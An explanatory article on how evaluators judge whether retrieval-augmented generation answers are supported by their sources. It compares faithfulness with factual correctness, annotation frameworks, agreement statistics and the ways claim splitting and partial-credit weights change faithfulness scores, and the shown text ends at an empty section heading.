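# Whether answers in retrieval-augmented generation are supported by their sources, and how to judge vague or partly supported claims

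## What does it mean for an answer to be supported by its sources?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of getting a language model to answer questions from documents. A search step picks a handful of passages from a collection, such as Wikipedia or a company's files, and places them in the model's prompt. The model then writes an answer. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which paired a retriever, which ranks passages for a question, with a generator, which produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from the question, the passages and the tokens already written.

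RAG lets a model answer from text that was not in its training data, and it gives the reader passages to check the answer against. But RAG doesn't force the model to keep to those passages. Any sentence in the answer may come from the many facts the model learned in training, or from a misreading of the passages.

Suppose someone asks when the Forth Bridge in Scotland opened, and the search returns two passages. The first is "The Forth Bridge, a railway bridge west of Edinburgh, opened on 4 March 1890." The second is "Construction of the Forth Bridge began in 1882 and employed more than 4,000 men." The model's answer is "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890. Work on it had started in 1879. John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed it." The first passage supports the opening date, but the second contradicts the starting date. The sentence about the designers is true, but neither passage mentions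 a designer. Researchers disagree about whether such a sentence is a fault, and this disagreement causes much of the confusion in the field.

### Claims, sources and entailment

Evaluators often break an answer into claims before they judge it. A claim is one factual statement, small enough to check separately. The sentence about the designers contains two claims, since a passage might name Fowler but not Baker. A claim also has to make sense out of context, so "work on it had started in 1879" becomes "construction of the Forth Bridge started in 1879". Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, add that a claim should keep the original's degree of certainty. An evaluator who changes "X is likely true" to "X is true" judges a claim the model didn't make.

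The source is the text that evaluators check a claim against. In RAG this normally means the retrieved passages, but the user's question can also contain statements, and evaluators have to decide whether those count. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user writes that Freedonia lies on the east coast, above New York, and asks for its capital. According to the retrieved passage, Freedonia is a fictional country from a 1933 Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. The model nevertheless names a capital and places it on the eastern coast, following the question and contradicting the passage. Whether that is an error depends on what Liu and colleagues call a conflict policy, a rule for which text takes precedence when two disagree. In their example the retrieved passages take precedence over everything else, so the answer fails. An evaluator who also accepted the user's question as a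 source would have some grounds for passing the eastern location.

A source supports a claim when it states or implies it. In the strict sense of "implies", called entailment, the claim must be true whenever the text is. Logicians write this as $D \models s$, for a document $D$ and a statement $s$. The passage about the opening date entails that the bridge opened in 1890, and also that it opened in the nineteenth century. It doesn't entail that the bridge opened before the First World War, because that also depends on when the war began, which the passage doesn't state. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) treats knowledge of the language (vocabulary, grammar, what people ordinarily mean by an expression) as part of every document, and knowledge of the world as something outside it. By this standard, the meaning of "nineteenth century" counts as part of the passage,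 but the date of the war does not.

### Supported, contradicted, or neither

A source can support a claim ($D \models s$), contradict it by entailing its negation ($D \models \neg s$), or do neither. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, call such claims supported, refuted and ungrounded, respectively, and point out that an ungrounded claim may well be true. Several annotation schemes add labels for claims that fall between supported and unsupported.

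Some retrieved passages may support a claim while others refute it. Jenkins and Cardei use VitaminC, a dataset that pairs claims with different revisions of the same Wikipedia paragraph. One claim is that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed on 10 February 2020. One revision gives 40,625 cases, which supports the claim, and another gives 40,627, which refutes it. In their test set, 1,196 of 2,000 claims had evidence on both sides. VitaminC is a collection of such contrasts, so we can't infer much about ordinary searches from that share, but a protocol still needs a rule for conflicting evidence. Jenkins and Cardei show the reader both sets of passages and side with whichever set contains the strongest single passage.

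Many papers use the older terms "intrinsic hallucination" for a claim that the source contradicts and "extrinsic hallucination" for one that it neither supports nor contradicts. The terms come from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, by Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020). They studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles and counted any part of a summary that the article did not support as a hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the article. For instance, one article named Sadiq Khan as a likely rival in the race for mayor of London, and a summary called him a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the article lacks. Another summary of the same article correctly dated the election to 2016, but the article never mentioned the year.

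On this original definition, a summary contains an intrinsic hallucination if it uses the article's material to make a claim the article doesn't confirm, even if the article doesn't contradict it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) introduced the now usual, narrower definition, in which intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source and extrinsic ones are neither supported nor contradicted by it. Its example of an intrinsic hallucination is a summary that puts the approval of the first Ebola vaccine in 2021 when the source gives 2019. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2023) restricted "extrinsic" to output that neither the source nor an external knowledge base can verify. The correct year in the election summary is therefore extrinsic by the first two definitions but not by Huang's, because anyone can look it up.

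The meaning of "hallucination" has changed even more. Liu and colleagues trace the term from machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence, through summarisation to a looser present use, where it often means fluent text that is false. In their example, a model is given the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked for his address. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has none. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who works on general question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues propose counting a claim as a hallucination only when it is false according to a reference that the evaluator has named in advance. If the reference cannot settle the claim, they label it "unknown" and do not count it, whereas Maynez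 and colleagues would. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

### Faithfulness and factual correctness

Two separate properties lie underneath these disputes. Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports an answer's claims, whether or not they are true. Factual correctness is whether the claims are true of the world, whatever the source contains. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two as formulas. Their setting is question answering without retrieval, where a dataset supplies short reference answers, so the reference $R$ plays the part that the passages play in RAG. Write $C_a$ for the claims in an answer $a$, $V$ for the claims that are specific enough to check, and $T$ for the claims that are true. Each formula then yields 1 if the answer is a hallucination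 and 0 if it is not:

$$y_{\text{faith}}(a,R) = \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, c \in C_a : R \not\models c\right]$$

$$y_{\text{fact}}(a,R) = \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, c \in C_a : R \models \neg c \;\lor\; (c \in V \land c \notin T)\right]$$

An answer fails on faithfulness if it contains at least one claim $c$ that the reference $R$ does not entail ($R \not\models c$). It fails on factual correctness if at least one claim either contradicts the reference ($R \models \neg c$) or is a specific, checkable detail (a name, a date, a number) that is false. The two criteria differ because non-entailment is a much weaker condition than contradiction. A reference contradicts only a small part of what it leaves out.

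Valjakka and colleagues describe four kinds of answer. In the first three rows below, the question is what the capital of France is, and in the last row it is what colour the sky is on a clear day.

| Kind of answer | Reference | Answer | $y_{\text{faith}}$ | $y_{\text{fact}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, nothing added | Paris | "Paris." | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, with a false detail | Paris | "Paris, founded in 1887." | 1 | 1 |
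| Wrong | Paris | "Lyon." | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, with a true detail absent from the reference | Blue | "Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean." | 1 | 0 |

The answer "Paris" makes one claim, which the reference entails. For "Paris, founded in 1887", both formulas give 1. The answer is unfaithful because the reference contains no founding date, and factually incorrect because an annotator who looks up the date finds it false. "Lyon" contradicts the reference, and a coherent reference cannot entail what it contradicts, so both formulas give 1 again. The formulas give different results only for the cerulean sky. The reference doesn't mention shades of blue, so the answer is unfaithful, but Valjakka and colleagues judge the added detail accurate, so the answer is factually correct.

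The example about the designers of the Forth Bridge belongs in that last row. According to the paper, "Paris, the capital of France" belongs there too, because the one-word reference lacks the extra phrase. But if the question counts as part of the source, the question and reference together cover the answer completely. As in the Freedonia example, though in a milder form, a choice about the source can change the label without any change in the answer. The choice of criterion matters at least as much in practice. Valjakka and colleagues found that automatic judges, which are models that label answers in place of people, often gave quite different labels when the prompt described the other criterion.

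The formulas can also differ in the opposite direction, when the source itself is wrong. If a passage gave 1980 as the opening year of the Forth Bridge and the model repeated it, the answer would be faithful to the passage but false. This hardly arises for Valjakka and colleagues, whose annotators treated the reference answers as the primary evidence. It is a common risk in RAG, because a search can return outdated or mistaken pages. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite half of the retrieved passages with plausible errors, such as altered dates and names, to encourage answers that were faithful to the passages but wrong about the world.

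The same paper shows how far apart the two properties can lie. Fadeeva and colleagues asked small language models 76 questions, gave them three Wikipedia passages for each, and told them to draw about equally on the passages and on their own knowledge. For one of these models, Llama 3B Instruct, 91% of the claims were true and only 37% were faithful. Their paper connects the two figures by a simple identity:

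$$P(\text{true}) = P(\text{faithful})\,P(\text{true} \mid \text{faithful}) + P(\text{unfaithful})\,P(\text{true} \mid \text{unfaithful})$$

Even if every faithful claim was true, about 86% of the unfaithful ones must also have been true for 91% of all claims to be true. The instruction to mix in outside facts lowered faithfulness, so the 37% figure doesn't estimate how faithful RAG systems normally are. Still, these results show that a lack of support can be very weak evidence that a claim is false.

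Lack of support used to be a better guide to whether a claim was false. In the summaries that Maynez and colleagues collected from the systems of 2020, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong, so an evaluator who treated unsupported claims as false would seldom have erred. But annotators also found unsupported material in 77% of the sentences that BBC journalists had written to introduce their own articles, and the researchers presumed those sentences to be factual. Journalists can draw on knowledge that isn't in the article. Language models can now also draw on a great deal of information outside their sources, so judging support and judging truth give different results more often than they used to.

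Researchers disagree about whether a RAG system should have to be faithful to its passages or only factually correct. Fadeeva and colleagues argue that catching false claims matters more than catching unfaithful ones, and that a true statement from outside the passages is not a hallucination. Maynez and colleagues took a similar view of summaries. Valjakka and colleagues criticise the faithfulness criterion in general question answering but accept that it is often the right target in RAG. The right standard depends on how the reader uses the answer. Someone who only wants to know who designed the bridge loses nothing if the model supplies the correct names from memory. Someone who relies on the passages as evidence, as a lawyer or a nurse might, cannot tell whether an unsupported statement is true or invented without doing more research. Faithfulness is also easier to evaluate, because an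 evaluator can usually judge it from the text at hand, while checking factual correctness requires searching other sources. Most RAG benchmarks measure faithfulness.

### The "according to" test

Entailment is a notion from logic, and annotators need something they can apply to ordinary sentences. The most influential attempt is Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a framework from Google that Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues present in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). Its core is a test that any speaker of the language can try. A statement $s$ is attributable to the passages $P$ that the system offers as its source if a "generic hearer" would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to $P$, $s$".

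Rashkin and colleagues require $s$ to be read at a fixed time and in its context. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was false in 2010 and has been true since late 2016, so an annotator has to fix a date before checking it against a passage that gives his death as 29 November 2001. In their running example of context, a user asks about Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old". The annotator can't check this reply on its own, and first has to expand it into what linguists call an explicature, a paraphrase with the same meaning that can stand by itself: George Harrison was 25 years old when "Wonderwall Music" was released. The passage doesn't state his age, but it gives his birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, which makes him 25, so the hearer may accept the statement.

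Under the full definition, the "according to" test applies only if three conditions are met. The system must supply passages along with the sentence, the sentence must be interpretable in its context, and its paraphrase must be a declarative statement, which rules out questions. Annotators first see the answer without the source and decide whether they can understand it. They then see the source and decide whether it supports all of the information in the answer. Rashkin and colleagues hide the source at first because readers who can see it tend to work out what a vague pronoun refers to without noticing that they have done so. Under the instructions, an answer is not fully attributable if it is misleadingly worded or changes even a slight detail of the source.

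AIS tests whether a statement is faithful to its source, not whether it is true. A statement can be attributable to a worthless page, and Rashkin and colleagues expect evaluators to assess the quality of sources separately. The literature has several names for faithfulness. Rashkin and colleagues use "attribution" to mean the accurate use of source documents to support generated text. Dialogue researchers prefer "groundedness", and researchers working on automatic scoring often use "factual consistency", which is easy to mistake for factual correctness. "Attribution" suggests that the system points to its passages, but all these terms describe much the same relation between text and claim.

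The weak point of the definition is that it relies on a generic hearer, and no such person exists. Ding and colleagues illustrate the problem with an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus, which reports that he first wore a green jacket in 1963 and had six by 1986. A summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan would take the article to mean this, because the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, but other readers would think it was about clothing. Two annotators could therefore apply the "according to" test honestly and reach opposite verdicts. Ding and colleagues respond with a separate label for claims that need outside knowledge, which relies on their distinction between knowing the language and knowing the world. That distinction is disputable here, because a golf fan could fairly insist that "green jacket" is simply another expression for a Masters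 title.

Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that cultural background and expertise will affect annotators' judgments, and they list statements where this is likely. One gives the running time of the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy as 558 minutes, based on a passage that gives the lengths of three films. The sum is right, but the annotator has to know that those three films make up the trilogy. Their own data show the effect on a small scale. On one set of conversational answers, pairs of trained annotators agreed with each other about attribution 89% of the time, but they agreed with the consensus of two of the paper's authors only 78% of the time. Many of the disputed answers involved names. For example, an answer about John Mayer's charity relied on a sentence that gave only the founder's surname. The annotators accepted the answer as supported, but the authors did not. The comparison is rough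 because it covers only 50 examples, but the authors were clearly stricter than the annotators.

### How far annotators agree

Because verdicts depend on who gives them, studies report annotator agreement, which is how often people who work separately choose the same label. The raw percentage can be misleadingly high when one label dominates, since two people who answer "supported" nearly every time will usually agree even if they ignore the sources. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels and $p_e$ is the share expected if both annotators assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two annotators label 100 claims and match on 90 of them. If each calls half of the claims supported, $p_e$ is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$,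 and kappa is 0.8. If each calls 90 of the claims supported, $p_e$ rises to $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, and kappa falls to 0.44. Some researchers find this too harsh and use Kilem Gwet's AC1, which keeps the formula but estimates chance agreement between two labels as $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average share of claims that the annotators call supported. AC1 is 0.8 in the even case and 0.88 in the lopsided one, so a kappa from one study and an AC1 from another are not comparable. Valjakka and colleagues report a result close to the even case for factual correctness, where two annotators matched on 271 of 300 answers, with a kappa of 0.81. Fadeeva and colleagues had pairs of annotators judge 100 claims for both truth and faithfulness. The annotators agreed on truth for 87% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.55, and on faithfulness for 78%, with a kappa of 0.59. Kappa is slightly lower for truth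 despite the higher raw agreement because nearly all of the claims were true, which made agreement by chance more likely.

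## How is a faithfulness score computed?

Most faithfulness scores come from the same basic procedure. An evaluator splits the answer into claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, picks the passages to check it against, judges whether those passages support it, and combines the verdicts into a number. A language model usually carries out most of these steps. Each step can be done in different ways, so two scores called "faithfulness" can differ widely for the same answer.

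The two earlier passages about the Forth Bridge state that the railway bridge opened on 4 March 1890, and that construction began in 1882 and employed more than 4,000 men. Suppose the model now answers: "The Forth Bridge is a railway bridge that opened in 1890. Construction began in late 1882 and employed more than 4,000 men. John Fowler designed the bridge." An evaluator might split this answer into five claims.

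| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The Forth Bridge is a railway bridge. | Supported |
| The Forth Bridge opened in 1890. | Supported |
| Construction of the Forth Bridge began in late 1882. | Partly supported |
| Construction of the Forth Bridge employed more than 4,000 men. | Supported |
| John Fowler designed the Forth Bridge. | Not supported |

The claim about late 1882 gets a partial verdict because the passage gives the year but not the part of the year.

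### Splitting the answer into claims

*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version of the procedure that later tools have copied or adapted. RAGAS, short for Retrieval Augmented Generation Assessment, gives a language model the question and the answer and tells it to create one or more statements from each sentence of the answer, but doesn't define how small a statement should be. *CREDENCE* (2026), a framework for splitting sentences into claims, sets four requirements: each claim contains at most one checkable assertion, the claims together cover the meaning of the sentence, every entity in the sentence appears in at least one claim, and no two claims are near-paraphrases.

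Repeated or trivial claims affect the score because the number of claims is its denominator. If the splitter added "The Forth Bridge is a bridge" to the list above, the share of supported claims would rise from three in five to four in six, though the answer hadn't changed. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites earlier research in which trivial claims inflated scores in this way. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how benchmarks measure hallucination, concludes that claim-level scores produced with different splitting rules are not interchangeable.

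The splitter has to add the bridge's name to "Construction began in late 1882" so that the claim can be read alone, but it can lose other information while rewriting a sentence. Suppose an answer states that in 1890 the Forth Bridge had the longest span of any cantilever bridge. If the splitter drops the date, the claim becomes "The Forth Bridge has the longest span of any cantilever bridge". A passage about 1890 doesn't support that, so a faithful sentence fails. Dropping "may" from "storms may close the bridge" has the same effect. An unfaithful sentence can also pass if the answer overstates the source and the splitter softens the wording.

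Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also remove the connection between two facts. "The bridge opened late because storms stopped the work" might become "The bridge opened late" and "Storms stopped the work". A source could support both claims without showing that the storms caused the delay, and the causal link would go unchecked. Under the annotation guidelines in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a claim therefore fails if it loses a causal, temporal, comparative or conditional relation, or the attribution of a statement to a speaker.

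Hand checks suggest that language models seldom make such mistakes. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims split from 15 answers and found that 409 were true to the answer and 397 made sense alone. The splitter had missed three claims. For *VetScore* (2026), a scoring method for veterinary answers, the researchers checked 120 segments and found problems in 11. In five the meaning had shifted slightly, three were not fully split, two had an unresolved reference such as a pronoun, and one produced an uninformative claim. Correcting the splits changed the scores of the affected segments by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 when averaged over all 120.

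Despite these reassuring averages, small changes of wording matter more in some answers than in others. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) tested two models on three-part questions for which the supplied material covered only some parts. When he told the models to answer only from that material, most of the remaining errors were overstatements, such as changing "most programmes require 6.5" to "the score needed is 6.5". The verdict on such a claim depends on one word, so a splitter that drops or adds a qualifier can reverse it.

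### Choosing the passages and giving a verdict

RAGAS checks each claim against all the retrieved passages together. Other methods check one passage at a time, which is a problem for claims that need two. "The Forth Bridge opened less than ten years after construction began" follows from the two passages combined, but from neither alone. But a judge may do better with less text. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) tried giving an automatic judge several passages at once and had the impression that it did better with one at a time. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting claims improved fact-checking results when annotators had matched evidence to each smaller claim and the verdicts on those claims were reliable. With coarser evidence and noisier verdicts, splitting could make no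 difference or make results worse.

The amount of retrieved text also affects the score. *RagChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation framework developed largely at Amazon, found that models tended to be more faithful when given more or longer passages. This may partly be a real improvement, since a model with more material has less need to rely on what it learned in training. But a larger source also makes any claim more likely to match something in it, and the score doesn't separate the two effects.

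To judge each claim, RAGAS asks a language model for a short explanation and then a yes or no. RAGChecker also uses two outcomes, entailed or not entailed. DeepEval, another evaluation tool, instead counts a claim as faithful unless it contradicts the source. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) shows the effect of this rule by testing one model with several retrieval methods and once with no passages at all. With passages, the DeepEval scores were between 0.893 and 0.902. Without passages, the score was 0.978, because there was nothing to contradict. Under the RAGAS rule, an answer with no source should score close to zero, since an empty source supports almost nothing.

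Refusals are also hard to score. If a model answers only "I don't know", there may be no claims to check, and the score is then zero divided by zero. Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ragR*, a version of RAGAS for the R programming language, say that such answers contain nothing for faithfulness to verify, and they left unanswerable questions out of their validation study. Mohammadi found that RAGAS treated "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim. It also penalised advice and arithmetic on figures in the source. He judged five of 20 hand-labelled answers free of unsupported claims, but RAGAS scored all 20 below 1. His sample is small, but it shows that a model can get a lower score for correctly admitting a gap in its source.

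### Combining the verdicts

RAGAS divides the number of supported claims by the number of all claims. If $S$ is the set of claims and $V$ the set of claims that the judge finds supported, the faithfulness score is

$$F = \frac{|V|}{|S|}$$

Ru and colleagues define faithfulness in RAGChecker as

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\left|\{c_i^{(m)} \mid c_i^{(m)} \in \{\text{chunk}_j\}\}\right|}{\left|\{c_i^{(m)}\}\right|}$$

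Here $m$ is the model's answer, $c_i^{(m)}$ are its claims, and $\text{chunk}_j$ are the retrieved passages. The symbol $\in$ means "is entailed by" rather than "is a member of". The two formulas therefore express the same fraction, and any difference in scores comes from how each tool splits and checks the claims.

RAGChecker also compares the answer with a reference answer, and this divides the unsupported claims into two groups. "Self-knowledge" is the share of all claims that the passages don't entail but the reference answer does. "Hallucination" is the share that neither entails. Every unsupported claim falls into one group or the other, so

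$$\text{Faithfulness} = 1 - \text{Hallucination} - \text{Self-knowledge}$$

If the reference answer names Fowler as the designer but doesn't mention late 1882, the claim about late 1882 counts as not entailed, because RAGChecker has no partial verdict. Self-knowledge and hallucination are then 0.2 each, and faithfulness is 0.6. RAGChecker separately measures context utilisation, which is how much of the relevant retrieved material appears in the answer.

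An evaluator who does use a partial verdict has to give it a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. With $n_s$ supported claims and $n_p$ partly supported claims out of $n$, the score is

$$F_w = \frac{n_s + w\,n_p}{n}$$

The Forth Bridge answer has three supported claims, one partly supported and one unsupported. Its score is 0.6 if partial support gets no credit, 0.7 if it gets half credit, and 0.8 if it gets full credit. A finer splitter could avoid the partial verdict by separating "construction began in 1882" from "construction began late in the year". Four of six claims would then be supported, for a score of 0.67, with no change in how the passages are read.

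Scores for short answers are also coarse. Rehman and colleagues' 90 test answers contained 383 claims, or about four each. Their 30 answers about *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* contained only 77, or about 2.6 each, so a single verdict typically moves the score of one of these answers by more than a third. The overall score also depends on how an evaluator averages over answers. Suppose one answer has two claims, both supported, and another has 20, ten of them supported. The average of the two scores is 0.75, but only 12 of the 22 claims, or 55%, are supported.

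### Whole answer, sentence or claim

An evaluator can also judge each sentence, or the answer as a whole. In the Forth Bridge answer, the first sentence is fully supported, the second is partly supported and the third is unsupported. The answer as a whole is partly supported. Changing the unit affects the score more than changing the weight does in the claim-level example.

| Unit of judgement | Partial counts as 0 | Partial counts as 0.5 | Partial counts as 1 |
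|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Sentence | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Whole answer | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

Belikova and Rykov show a similar effect for tools that mark the unsupported parts of an answer. They scored one tool's output against annotations at the character, word, entity and sentence levels, using the usual metric for each, and the scores ranged from 0.27 to 1.00.

Larger units save work because an annotator gives one verdict instead of several. They also suit decisions about the answer as a whole. *Generate but Verify* (Filice, Haramaty and colleagues, 2025) points out that many RAG applications assess an answer's faithfulness to decide whether to use a fallback. Under the usual rule for whole answers, one unsupported claim makes the answer unfaithful. *JointCQ* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations, applies this rule at two levels: a sentence fails if any of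 its claims fails, and an answer fails if any of its sentences fails.

All-or-nothing scoring, in which an answer passes only if every claim is supported, penalizes long answers. If each of $n$ claims independently has probability $p$ of being supported, the answer passes with probability $p^n$. When each claim is 95% likely to be supported, about 36% of 20-claim answers pass ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$), compared with 77% of five-claim answers. A model could therefore improve its score by writing shorter answers. For 90% of 20-claim answers to pass, each claim would have to be about 99.5% likely to be supported.

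The calculation assumes that claims fail independently, which is doubtful for claims from one answer. If the search returns the wrong passages, for instance, many claims may fail together. The same average claim-level score of 95% can therefore produce very different pass rates. If 95% of answers were entirely supported and 5% entirely unsupported, 95% would pass. If every answer contained exactly one unsupported claim out of 20, none would pass. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) notes that standard metrics assume independence and tests one way in which that assumption might fail. Earlier studies had found more hallucinations towards the end of long outputs, but this one found no systematic increase. That result concerns the position of errors within an answer, so errors could still cluster in particular answers.

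People don't seem to apply the all-or-nothing rule consistently, even where a benchmark assumes it. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied four collections of summaries, where each summary had a single human label of faithful or unfaithful. They had five language models judge every sentence separately, then combined the verdicts by taking either the minimum or the mean. The minimum is 0 if any sentence fails, while the mean gives partial credit, so a three-sentence summary with one failed sentence has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. In two of the collections, the human labels correlated better with the mean than with the minimum for all five models. In the other two, this was true for three of the five.

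The minimum might also correlate poorly because the models make mistakes. One wrong verdict can turn the minimum from 1 to 0, but it changes the mean much less. Zhang and colleagues worked out how high the models' error rates could be before this would undermine their conclusion, then labelled 492 sentences by hand and found error rates below that limit. They also checked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had accepted, and found that 61 were unsupported. These are summaries rather than RAG answers, but annotators face much the same task with both. If a benchmark ranks automatic scorers by their agreement with annotators' labels for whole texts, a scorer can do well by overlooking an isolated error, as the annotators did.

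Claim-level scoring avoids this problem and shows where the errors are, but the score depends on how the answer is split into claims. Anyone reporting a faithfulness score therefore has to state the unit scored and, for claims, the splitting method.

### Scoring by citation

Many RAG systems attach citations to their sentences, so an evaluator can check each sentence against the passage it cites instead of everything the search returned. The best-documented example is the RAG track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared evaluations. In 2024 Thakur and colleagues compared 45 submissions on 36 topics and collected nearly 11,000 human judgements. A sentence received a weight of 1 (full support) if the cited passage backed all of its information, 0.5 (partial support) if the passage backed some of it, and 0 (no support) otherwise.

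Systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, and the organisers couldn't afford to check them all, so they judged only the first. Suppose an answer has $n$ sentences, of which $m$ have at least one citation, and let $w_i$ be the weight for cited sentence $i$. Then

$$\text{Weighted precision} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \qquad\qquad \text{Weighted recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i$$

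Thakur and colleagues give the example of a three-sentence answer. The cited passages partly support one sentence and fully support another, and the third has no citation. Precision is $(0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75$, and recall is $(0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5$. The Forth Bridge answer would get the same scores if its first two sentences cited the right passages and the sentence about Fowler had no citation.

By these formulas, recall equals precision multiplied by $m/n$, the share of sentences with a citation, so the two scores are identical when every sentence has one. A system can raise its precision by citing passages only for the sentences most likely to be supported, but this lowers its recall. Thakur and colleagues intend precision to penalise needless citations, but only the first cited passage is judged, so a system can add 19 irrelevant ones after it without lowering either score. The order of the citations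 matters for the same reason. In its instructions for the following year, TREC (2025) tells teams to list each sentence's citations from strongest to weakest support.

If the system retrieves a supporting passage but cites the wrong one, RAGAS still counts the sentence's claims as supported, while the TREC method gives the sentence no credit. The stricter result makes sense if a citation is meant to let the reader check the sentence. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) combines the two approaches by splitting the answer into claims and checking each claim against its own citations.

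### Is half credit justified?

The weight given to partial support can have a large effect on the score. In the TREC study, people working without seeing an automatic verdict judged 2,752 sentences fully supported, 1,652 partly supported and 2,338 unsupported. The average score is 0.41 if partial support counts for nothing, 0.53 at half credit and 0.65 at full credit. The weight can also change how systems rank. A system with 60% of its sentences fully supported and the rest unsupported scores 0.6 at any weight. A system with 40% fully supported and 50% partly supported scores 0.4 if partial support counts for nothing, but 0.65 at half credit.

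Thakur and colleagues define the metric with the weight of 0.5 but don't derive it. The best argument for the weight is that it estimates how much of a sentence is supported. *CiteEval* (2025), a method for evaluating citations, gives the example of a sentence saying that a hub repeats everything it hears, whereas a switch can identify and direct traffic. The cited passage supports the claim about the hub but not the one about the switch, so half credit gives the same result as counting claims. More generally, if a partly supported sentence contains $k$ claims, and every number of supported claims from 1 to $k-1$ is equally likely, the average supported share is one half.

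But a good system is not equally likely to produce each possible number of supported claims. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, a partly supported sentence with three claims usually has only one unsupported claim, and the average supported share is 0.65. With four claims, it is 0.73. Half credit therefore undervalues long, partly supported sentences from reliable systems. The argument for half credit also fails for a single claim such as "construction began in late 1882", which has no separate claims to count unless the evaluator splits it again.

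Some researchers use finer scales instead. The rubric in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) has five levels, with partial support in the middle. Converting the middle level to 0.5 assumes that the levels are evenly spaced, but they don't all measure the same thing. The second-highest level is for claims that leave out some points from the passage, which measures completeness rather than support. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) uses a scale from −1 for a refuted claim to 1 for a fully supported one, with steps of 0.1 for partial support. A claim with a small gap can therefore score higher than one with a large gap, but the instructions don't explain how to tell 0.6 from 0.7.

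Another approach is to base the weight on the trouble partial support causes the reader. *CiteEval* argues that the sentence about hubs and switches can't earn the top rating, even with the best available citation, because the reader still has to check the unsupported part elsewhere. Mohammadi considers it worse to add an unsupported statement to a correct answer than to fill a gap with a guess, since the reader can't tell which sentence came from the source. Both arguments support a weight below 1, but neither gives a reason to choose 0.5 in particular. A partly supported sentence might deserve no credit when the reader is a nurse looking up a dose, but most of the credit when the reader is browsing for background. An evaluator who doesn't know the reader's needs can report the scores at weights 0 and 1, which for the TREC judgements are 0.41 and 0.65.

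## Did the model use the documents or only agree with them?

A faithfulness score compares an answer with its source, so it doesn't show how the model arrived at the answer. A model can write a sentence from what it learned in training, and the retrieved passages may happen to contain the same fact. Support and use are therefore separate properties. The table shows their four combinations for the two earlier passages about the Forth Bridge, which put the start of construction in 1882 and the opening on 4 March 1890.

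| | The model used the passages | The model did not use the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | It takes the date from the passage and writes "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890." | It already knew the date from training, writes "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890", and then cites the passage that agrees. |
| Not supported | It mixes up the two dates and writes "The Forth Bridge opened in 1882." | It writes "John Fowler designed the Forth Bridge" from memory. Neither passage mentions a designer. |

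The two supported answers can be identical, including the citation, so a reader can't tell which one came from memory. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call the one from memory post-rationalisation. They count a citation as faithful only if the search returned the cited document and that document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. They use "correctness" for what most RAG researchers call faithfulness.

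Context utilisation is how far the retrieved passages shaped the answer. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, argue that it matters because a passage that didn't produce a claim cannot confirm it. This seems too strong, since a reliable passage that supports a claim is evidence for it however the model came to write the claim. Whether the model used a passage matters more for predicting what it will do when the documents change. Suppose a model correctly answers that a country's sales tax is 20% and cites a government page. If the rate rises to 22% and the page changes, a model that relied on the page will give the new rate, while one that relied on memory may still answer 20%.

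### Citations added after the answer

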